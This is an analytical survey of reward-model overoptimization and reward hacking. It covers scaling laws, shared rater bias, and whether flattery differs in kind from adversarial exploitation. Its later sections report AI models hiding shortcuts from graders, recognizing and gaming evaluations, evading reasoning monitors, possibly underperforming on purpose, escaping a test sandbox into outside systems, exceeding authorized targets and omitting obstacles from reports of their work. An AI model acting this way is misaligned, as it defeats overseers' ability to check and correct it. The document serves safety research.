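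They also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. Suppose a developer divides training into *k* rounds, fits a new reward model for each, and covers a distance of d/k per round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Relabelling thus adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. The formula also implies that *k* rounds multiply the peak score by *k*. This cannot hold for arbitrarily large *k*, and Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail beyond some number of rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, but that each further round helps less.

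Two other results fit the extremal reading of β. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a mismatch between the answers a reward model learned from and those the policy now writes. Correcting for this mismatch required no new labels and led to a higher final reward than standard training, which stagnated early. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters for training the same policy. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest model, but answer length was much more stable with the largest.

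The split between α and β is an interpretation. A cue that raters overrate in ordinary answers would also change the slope from the start. A bend doesn't prove extremal failure, because random errors that are larger on bad answers can also produce one. Measuring the regressional part requires the proxy's slope, but the researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The fitted constants can also be misleading. In the earlier example, approval and quality have a correlation of 0.8 and a circle cuts off the most extreme answers. Under weak optimization, approval grows by about 1.2 per unit of d and quality by about 0.9, so there is a regressional loss. But fitting d(α − βd) to the results from *n* = 10 to *n* = 1,000,000 gives an α of about 1.3. This is higher than approval's growth rate, which would imply no regressional loss.

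KL distance is not comparable across methods, so the constants fitted to each method are not comparable either. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. Sources disagree about the effect of the KL penalty. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that it only stopped training earlier on the same curve, but they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

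Above all, both constants describe only R − U, because the experiment treats the gold model's judgments as correct. The same mechanisms can also operate between a human rater's judgments and true quality, but the experiment doesn't show at what KL they would.

### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

The curves do not say how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a simple case in which answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the average gain in quality is at most

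σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Roughly, then, the gain grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, log *M* or *K*.

The *K* part holds because a policy that moves *K* nats from its starting point can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). The *M* part holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and carry no information about any others, so the best a developer can do is find the top one of about 2*pM* normal draws. That maximum grows so slowly that, even if every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38 percent. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once *K* reaches about 12 nats. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a method that comes within a constant factor of the limit.

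For the experiment, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold rater and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached at any *n*.

With accurate labels, a straight line in √(log *M*) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in this peak. For the smallest reward model, it explained 99.2 percent, compared with 99.0 percent for a line in log *M*, 80.3 percent for √*M* and 57.1 percent for *M*. The difference between the √(log *M*) and log *M* lines was statistically significant only for the two larger models. When the researchers randomly changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95 or 96 percent.

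Aouad and colleagues chose the best *n* for each amount of data, so their fits test the log *M* half of the law but not the *K* half. The gold scores were not normally distributed, so the law seems to hold under some departure from its assumptions. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

Their proof also helps explain when quality falls and when it only levels off. It uses a reward model that scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. A policy's average score under this model equals its average quality, so quality cannot fall while the score rises. For quality to fall, the reward model must score unfamiliar answers higher than its data justify. Similarly, a human rater would have to be too generous towards unfamiliar answers, not merely uncertain about them.

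If raters share a bias, the limit applies to approval. More comparisons allow a larger gain in approval, but quality improves only as far as it is correlated with approval. A developer who collects ten times as many labels from the same hurried raters can safely optimize harder for what those raters like, but quality may not improve as much.

### A rare answer that wins late

Shared bias can also cause harm late in optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the reward is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that raters like.

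| Answer | Starting share | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst but has the highest reward by a narrow margin. Gans gives the average quality before training and in the limit of strong optimization, and the formula for KL-regularized training gives the values in between. λ is the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

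| Penalty weight λ | KL (nats) | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, because the first leads by 0.14 points. This is a real improvement. The third answer's lead over the first is only 0.02 points, so it matters little until λ is small. The third answer overtakes the first when

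1/λ = log(share of first / share of third) / (reward of third − reward of first),

which is 160 here, or λ of about 0.006. Rarity gives surprisingly weak protection because it enters through a logarithm. If the third answer were ten times rarer, the switch would come at 1/λ of about 275.

Best-of-*n* reaches this point sooner because it uses only the ranking, however narrow the lead. It picks the third answer whenever that answer appears among the *n* samples. Average quality peaks at 0.84 when *n* = 4, and from *n* = 19 onward it is lower than for an answer picked at random.

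The example does not fit the proposed ordering neatly. The bias adds the same bonus for the same feature to the reward at every step, and its harm comes late only because the answer that benefits most is rare. If the third answer made up 40 percent of the starting answers instead of 2, and the other two 30 percent each, quality would fall from the start. So a shared bias towards something common, such as agreement, does harm early, while a shared bias towards something unusual produces the rise and fall in quality that people associate with extremal Goodhart. The timing of the harm is therefore poor evidence for which variant caused it.

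A late reversal can also be beneficial. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every answer that agrees with a mistaken user has a reward of 1, while most corrections have a reward of 0 and a few have a much higher reward. If 1 percent of the corrections have a reward of 5 and the starting policy agrees with the user 20 percent of the time, agreement rises to 27 percent when the weight on reward is 0.5. It falls to about 22 percent at a weight of 1 and below 1 percent at a weight of 2, because the few high-reward corrections then outweigh the higher average reward for agreeing.

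Quality need not fall, even under the strongest optimization. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in many small artificial environments, such as grids and random mazes of states, on proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

Their explanation is geometric. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Inside the solid, a policy can move straight in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, which usually improves true reward too. Once it reaches a face, it has to move along that face and may end up at a corner with a lower true reward. The closer the proxy is to the true reward, the more likely both are to be highest at the same corner. This is much like the circle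 in the earlier extremal example, where approval and quality diverge because the range of possible answers has an edge.

Extremal failure can also come early. If a rater cannot judge even typical answers to a hard question, she is outside her range at *n* = 1, before any optimization. How early extremal failure starts therefore depends on the task and the rater as well as on KL. For routine tasks that raters can judge, the proposed ordering describes the average case fairly well.

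### Curves measured with people

Measurements with human judges came before the synthetic ones. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to different distances from their starting policy and asked people to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. People's preference for the models' summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. *RePO* (2025) cites a 2023 user study of overoptimization by Dubois and colleagues, though its own experiments use GPT-4 instead of human judges.

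The summarization study measured quality by human preference. The fall in preference shows that the reward model had stopped predicting what people preferred, which is again the gap R − U. If people had liked confident but inaccurate summaries, preference could have kept rising as accuracy fell.

Lambert describes a cheaper check with the same limitation. Researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fit a reward model to each half, optimize against one model, and score the results with the other. The second model reveals errors peculiar to the first, but both were trained on the same raters' preferences, so they tend to reproduce any bias those raters share.

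*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) aims to predict, before any optimization, how much human-rated quality will improve when a developer optimizes a given proxy at small KL. It uses repeated human ratings of a fixed set of items. This is feasible because the effect of weak optimization depends only on how the proxy and the ratings vary together among ordinary answers, but the forecast can fail under stronger optimization. In Gans's example, reward and quality go together in the starting answers, so a forecast from them would correctly predict the early gain and miss the later loss.

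Han and colleagues' experiment on heart reactions is the closest thing to a curve from real users, with three points. Hearts rose and the helpfulness score fell at every step, including the first, as one would expect if a shared bias acted from the start. But the baseline chatbot had already been trained on the helpfulness score, so adding almost any other goal would probably have lowered that score.

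No published curve appears to track both human approval and an independent measure of quality over a wide range of optimization strength. One reason is the time that rating takes. If a rater needs five minutes per answer, choosing the best of 1,000 answers to a single prompt takes 83 hours. A reward model fitted to the raters' judgments could choose instead, and raters would then judge only the winners. With 200 programming problems and six values of *n*, this would take 100 hours at five minutes per answer. Hidden tests could measure whether the winning programs work. Such an experiment would separate R − U from U − V at every strength tested, and its cost seems modest next to what laboratories already spend on ratings.

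### Capability as a separate axis

Limiting KL divergence constrains adversarial behavior much less than it constrains the other variants. Suppose a policy differs from its starting point on only one prompt in a thousand, where it always writes an answer that the starting policy would write once in a million attempts. Its average KL divergence is about 0.014 nats, less than a hundredth of the 1.8 nats of best-of-16. That would be enough to insert a vulnerability wherever the policy expects nobody to look. If the starting policy already plans around its raters, it can continue to do so with zero KL divergence. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially with little KL divergence.

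Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the KL at which gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold score were almost the same for both. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. They suggest that a larger policy may simply model the human demonstrations it learned from more accurately. The result is early evidence that size alone does not make a policy exploit a reward model sooner or more severely. But it covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for policies capable of adversarial strategies.

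*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers a wider range, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its reward models are language models that generate a verdict, either directly or after reasoning. With direct verdicts, larger policies reached higher quality, as judged by a separate reference model. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked highest but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked only near the end of the run.

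The newer experiment counts training steps instead of KL, so its result may not contradict the earlier finding. A larger policy that moves further per step would peak after fewer steps even if it peaked at the same KL. But Gao and colleagues found that the 6-billion-parameter policy moved less per step, so this explanation may be wrong. The newer paper does not attribute the early decline to any particular mechanism, and a high peak followed by a quick fall need not involve any model of the judge.

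Results from programming agents are mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well agents do on tests they can see and on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all did very well on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap, though it never disappeared. A capable model can often write software that works, so it has less need to exploit a flawed test.

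Training may matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that the exploit rate in this comparison was 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for the further-trained version. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from rates like these, because models differ in training, prompting and architecture as well as in size. Comparing sibling models avoids some of these problems. It also shows that capability and optimization are not fully independent, since the same training that changes a policy can teach it to look for exploits.

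*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for a threshold. In its programming environment, reward hacking appeared only above a certain model scale, and only in models that could predict, when probed, what their evaluator would accept. This held for more than one model family. Ordinary instruction training seemed to strengthen this predictive ability, while safety behavior partly kept models from using it to exploit the evaluator. A model can therefore be capable of exploiting its evaluator without doing so, and a developer who measured only the rate of exploits would miss that ability.

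All of these results involve automated tests or model judges. A hurried person has different weaknesses and may be easier or harder to predict than a test suite. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the 100-hour experiment with starting policies of several sizes, keeping *n* fixed. If the gap between approval and quality changed smoothly with size, the result would be compatible with shared bias or extremal failure. A sudden jump at some size would suggest that policies had begun to use a new ability, and researchers could then check whether the policy's errors followed its beliefs about what raters read.

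## Whether today's rating gaps differ in kind from adversarial exploitation

A sudden jump in the gap between approval and quality would be one sign that a model that exploits its raters is a new kind of problem. It would not settle the question, because "differ in kind" can mean at least four things.

Adversarial exploitation could differ in kind from today's rating gaps in four ways. The mechanism would differ if an adversary exploited rating errors with different causes from those behind today's gaps. The way the gap grows would differ if measurements on weaker models, or under weaker optimization, did not predict its size. The remedy would differ if the measures that shrink today's gaps had no effect on an adversary. The evidence would differ if developers could no longer make the observations that would reveal a gap.

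Two failures can be alike in one respect and differ in another. A bridge under increasingly heavy trucks bends and then collapses by a single mechanism, but someone who extrapolates from the bending will not foresee the collapse. Two infections can cause the same fever but need different drugs.

### The argument for a difference in kind

The argument starts with random errors, such as a tired rater skipping a paragraph. Nothing in the reply causes this kind of error, so a policy cannot write replies that make the next one more likely. An adversary, by contrast, submits a particular reply because it expects the rater to misjudge it.

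If today's rating gaps differ in kind from adversarial exploitation, trends from models that cannot choose errors need not hold for models that can. Gao and colleagues warn of this for their own curves, suggesting in their topics for future work that adversarial Goodhart may come with "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper". They also cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that found abrupt transitions in some reinforcement learning environments.

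Averaging across raters and collecting fresh comparisons would also stop working. Every rater would misjudge the reply the policy chose, and new labels would show no problem if the policy behaves well whenever it expects a comparison.

The last premise is that an adversary can wait, as in the treacherous turn. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes the same structure in an idealized method of prediction that weighs every possible hypothesis. Like the waiting adversary, a hypothesis could build an accurate early record and then use later predictions, which people have come to trust, to manipulate the world.

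The first premise is the weak point. It contrasts an adversary with random error, so it shows that adversarial exploitation differs from today's rating gaps only if random error is the main cause of those gaps.

### How much of today's gap is random

Truly random slips are equally likely on any wrong answer, so training cannot change how often they lead raters to approve one. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the share of wrong programs that raters approved rose from 29.6 percent before training to 47.9 percent after. Random slips can account for at most 29.6 of those 47.9 points, so at least 38 percent of the mistaken approvals after training had some cause in the programs themselves. For the reading test with the larger rise, the figure is 37 percent. Both are minimums, since some of the original approvals probably had such causes too. Both also depend on raters having been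 equally careful before and after training, which fits the records of their time and effort.

Shared bias therefore belongs in the comparison, and it looks much more like what an adversary uses. For an answer *y*, let

b(y) = E[X | y]

be the rating error averaged over raters and occasions. If error is purely random, b(y) is zero for every answer. A policy's average overrating is the average of b(y) over the answers it writes, whatever its goals may be. A model that flatters by habit and a model that plans around its rater both raise this average by writing answers with a high b(y). Neither can profit from a mistake that raters are not disposed to make, unless it first changes what they believe.

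Whether an error counts as random also depends on how much information the policy has about the rater. Suppose half of all raters overrate technical jargon by one point and the other half underrate it by one point. A policy with no information about its rater gains nothing on average from jargon. A policy that predicts the rater's taste correctly with probability *a*, and uses jargon only for raters it predicts will like it, gains (2*a* − 1)/2 points on average. That is nothing at *a* = 0.5, a quarter of a point at 0.75 and half a point at 1. The raters' errors are the same in every case, but a policy with better information can use errors that would otherwise be noise. Having several strangers rate each reply would remove most of the gain, because one reply cannot suit them all, but this check is missing when a chatbot learns from the ratings of the user it is talking to.

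The best argument for a difference of degree is that the same reward reinforces behaviors that require increasing amounts of information about people. General flattery requires only a rough idea of what people like. The targeted encouragement in Williams and colleagues' simulations required signs of which users were susceptible, and a planning model must predict what a particular rater will check. Training for approval does not distinguish between a model that has picked up a tone and one that has worked out why the tone succeeds.

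Flattery and adversarial exploitation can differ in kind even if there are intermediate cases, but a continuum between them makes it hard to place today's systems on one side. A better argument for the distinction concerns goals. A flattering system's behavior follows approval, so if raters come to prefer correction, further training will make it correct people. A system with a different goal would also learn to correct people, but only where this helped it stay in use. The two would be indistinguishable as long as approval served the second system's goal.

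Today's rating gaps and adversarial exploitation involve much the same rater errors, but who or what searches for those errors may differ in kind. Today they are found mostly through training, over many thousands of ratings, whereas an adversary could find them itself and would have its own reasons to keep looking.

### Whether the trend would break

A small calculation shows how a smooth improvement in ability can lead to an abrupt change in behavior. Say that a flawed reply earns one point more than a sound one if the rater passes it, perhaps because leaving out the hard part made room for things she likes. If she catches the flaw, the reply earns four points less. When she passes such replies with probability *a*, the flaw is worth

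*a* · 1 − (1 − *a*) · 4 = 5*a* − 4

points on average. Let flawed replies make up 1 percent of what the starting policy writes, and let the KL penalty weight be 0.1. The formula for the best policy then gives these shares.

| Chance that the rater passes the flaw | Average extra reward | Flawed replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.5 | 0.007% |
| 80% | 0 | 1% |
| 90% | +0.5 | 60% |
| 100% | +1 | 99.6% |

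Between the first row and the last, the replies become only somewhat better at getting past the rater, but the flaw goes from almost never appearing to almost always appearing. A developer who had tracked the share of flawed replies in weaker models would have seen training reduce it, and would have wrongly expected the same in stronger models.

This supports the warning from Gao and colleagues, but it weakens the inference from a broken trend to an adversary. Ordinary training against a fallible rater is enough to produce the jump without any goal or plan, much as a rare answer with slightly higher reward can win late in optimization. In this example, the chance that raters pass a flaw changes gradually and would have given warning of the jump. A developer could therefore track that chance using deliberately flawed samples instead of waiting for the policy to produce flaws unprompted.

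An adversary need not bend the curve. In a treacherous turn, approval matches quality for every rated reply at every optimization strength. They diverge when the system's circumstances change, and neither KL divergence nor *n* measures those circumstances.

A difference in kind is possible, so extrapolating existing curves to much more capable models would be unwise. But this warning is a forecast, since no experiment with human raters has yet shown such a break. Even if one did, the shape of the curve alone would not identify the cause.

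### Which repairs carry over

*Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes a separate remedy for each variant. For the regressional variant, it recommends a proxy more closely correlated with the goal. For the causal variant, it advises choosing among existing cases instead of acting on the proxy, or checking that the proxy causes the goal. For the extremal variant, it suggests settling for a value that is high but not too extreme.

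Garrabrant writes that people understand very little about how to deal with the adversarial variant. Apart from secrecy, he suggests only choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that adversaries have almost no control over which option wins, and he says this is not a good plan. His example is a wish to go to Mars. A complicated search for a good plan might return one that includes building a superintelligence, which gets the traveler to Mars and also kills them. A search for the fastest possible trip might leave no room for such additions, but that trip would probably involve acceleration that no human can survive, which is a failure of the extremal variant.

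The remedy for extremal Goodhart is to optimize less, while the remedy for adversarial Goodhart is to optimize more. In this respect the adversarial case does differ in kind, at least in theory. In practice, a developer cannot apply the adversarial remedy to human ratings, because it requires a simple proxy and a person's approval of a 500-word reply is far from simple.

Mild optimization also loses its guarantee if the starting policy already plans around its raters. The policy then ordinarily produces flawed replies, and sampling from the top-rated tenth will keep many of them.

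When developers relabel data to correct blind spots in the ratings, today's rating gaps differ from adversarial exploitation largely in how quickly the policy finds new blind spots. Suppose developers correct one blind spot every four weeks, and a policy that learns only through training takes three weeks to find the next. That policy exploits raters for one week in every four, while a policy that finds the next blind spot immediately exploits them all the time. Faster correction would help against the first policy but do little against the second.

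Other repairs do not separate the two cases in the way the argument for a difference in kind assumes. Averaging ratings fails against a bias that raters share, just as it fails against an adversary. Running the code, or checking lines that the model cannot predict, works against both habitual and planned faults.

When developers detect a fault, they often penalize it in training and expect it to become less common. This can do damage if the penalty falls on the signs of the fault, because the signs may disappear before the fault does.

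### Graders that capable models noticed

Google ran into this problem in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task properly) had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google disclosed the case in October 2026, when Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

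During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

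If the 26 percent figure approximates the growth in shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The penalty would have reduced openly mentioned shortcuts only slightly, from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

An automated grader, not a human rater, judged these outputs. It penalized admissions, and training produced fewer admissions and more shortcuts. The pattern is familiar from hurried people who judge a reply by what they can see. The result supports the view that the difference is one of degree, since it requires no plan to deceive. It also shows that a fault can grow while the evidence of it shrinks. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

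Other findings from 2026 concern models that recognize tests. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. It doesn't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but sees it as a prerequisite for getting around safeguards. It also warns that it may be hard to tell whether a model is optimizing for a good grade as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Recognizing a test is therefore evidence that a model has an ability an adversary would need, but not yet evidence of exploitation.

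OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports the company's finding that the model was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning on purpose, although it could not yet do so consistently on harder problems. The model's results looked excellent on another test, which OpenAI built after its agents escaped a secure test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When given difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

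That zero may reflect better judgment, recognition of the test, or both. A few days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that people should read it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November, and thezvi quotes its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading automated monitors that read its reasoning. The card also reports that the model more often left known obstacles out of its accounts of its work. These omissions are closer to the case of a human rater, because an account without the obstacles may well read better to a person who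 cannot check it. A separate test would be needed to show whether people do rate such accounts higher.

thezvi argues that similar scores mean lost ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. That follows only if awareness of the test improves the scores, and some results may point the other way. On dangerous biological capabilities, OpenAI's own tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Two human experts thought the new model weak at coming up with threats. His best guess is that the model sensed an evaluation and did less well than it could have. The evaluations may also simply have measured different things. If he is right, the model earned lower marks than it deserved, so that approval fell short of true capability. An adversary can have reasons to want that, and a developer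 who looks only for inflated ratings would miss it.

The evidence on Gemini 4 Argon is just as ambiguous. thezvi describes its evaluation awareness as much higher than before, with mixed evidence on how much this affects its behavior. In one reasoning passage, the model rejected a plan to tamper with a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It made the right choice, but its reason depends on having an audience. Many people behave well partly to protect their reputation. This does not make them adversaries, but their public conduct is weaker evidence of what they do in private.

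The closest case to misleading a human judge comes from Anthropic's findings. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese press report, its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes acted in ways that would mislead evaluators or users about the quality and completeness of its work. This happened in extreme, controlled settings that researchers had designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

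These findings, together with the experiment in which o3 broke its promises far more often when it believed the grader rewarded this, make it hard to argue that current models are unaware of their evaluators. But the studies have not demonstrated this with people. Nearly all of them used a program, a model or an artificial scenario instead of a human rater, and none measured both a human rater's approval and the true quality of the same outputs.

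### When a clean record stops being evidence

Recognition of tests matters most for the fourth sense of "kind". Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and observes no failures. If the model cannot distinguish tests from ordinary use, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the model fails in ordinary use at most about 0.3 percent of the time. But if the model recognizes a share *w* of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests are informative, and the limit rises to about 0.3/(1 − *w*) percent.

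| Share of tests the model recognizes | Upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 100% | No limit |

The developer loses evidence gradually over most of this range, and has lost little when the model recognizes half of its tests. Near the end the loss becomes severe, and in the last row no number of tests can help.

The developer also has to know which row applies. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that current ways of measuring this are imperfect. A developer who thinks the model recognizes 50 percent of the tests, when it really recognizes 99 percent, would believe that it fails at most 0.6 percent of the time, although the tests rule out only failure rates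 above 30 percent. More realistic tests lower the share that the model recognizes, but the developer still has to estimate that share.

Today's rating gaps leave more accessible evidence than a treacherous turn does. Even when a shared bias deceives every rater, the fault is still in the rated reply, where a better measurement can find it. The programmer, for example, learns that the confident diagnosis was wrong when his script runs out of memory again. With a treacherous turn, a better measurement of the rated replies would only confirm that they were good. The evidence is in other replies, written when the model detects no checking, and a developer can obtain it only by observing ordinary use in a way the model cannot detect. This is the strongest case for a difference in kind, although a model reaches that point gradually.

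METR, which evaluates AI models, ran into this limit when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, though it was judging a company's safety argument rather than a set of human ratings. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes the review as questioning the method while affirming the conclusion. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured ability on software tasks depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating.

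Assurance based on a model's limited capability is reasonable as long as the limit holds. Each more capable model needs a new judgment, because good ratings of the previous model don't show that the limit still holds.
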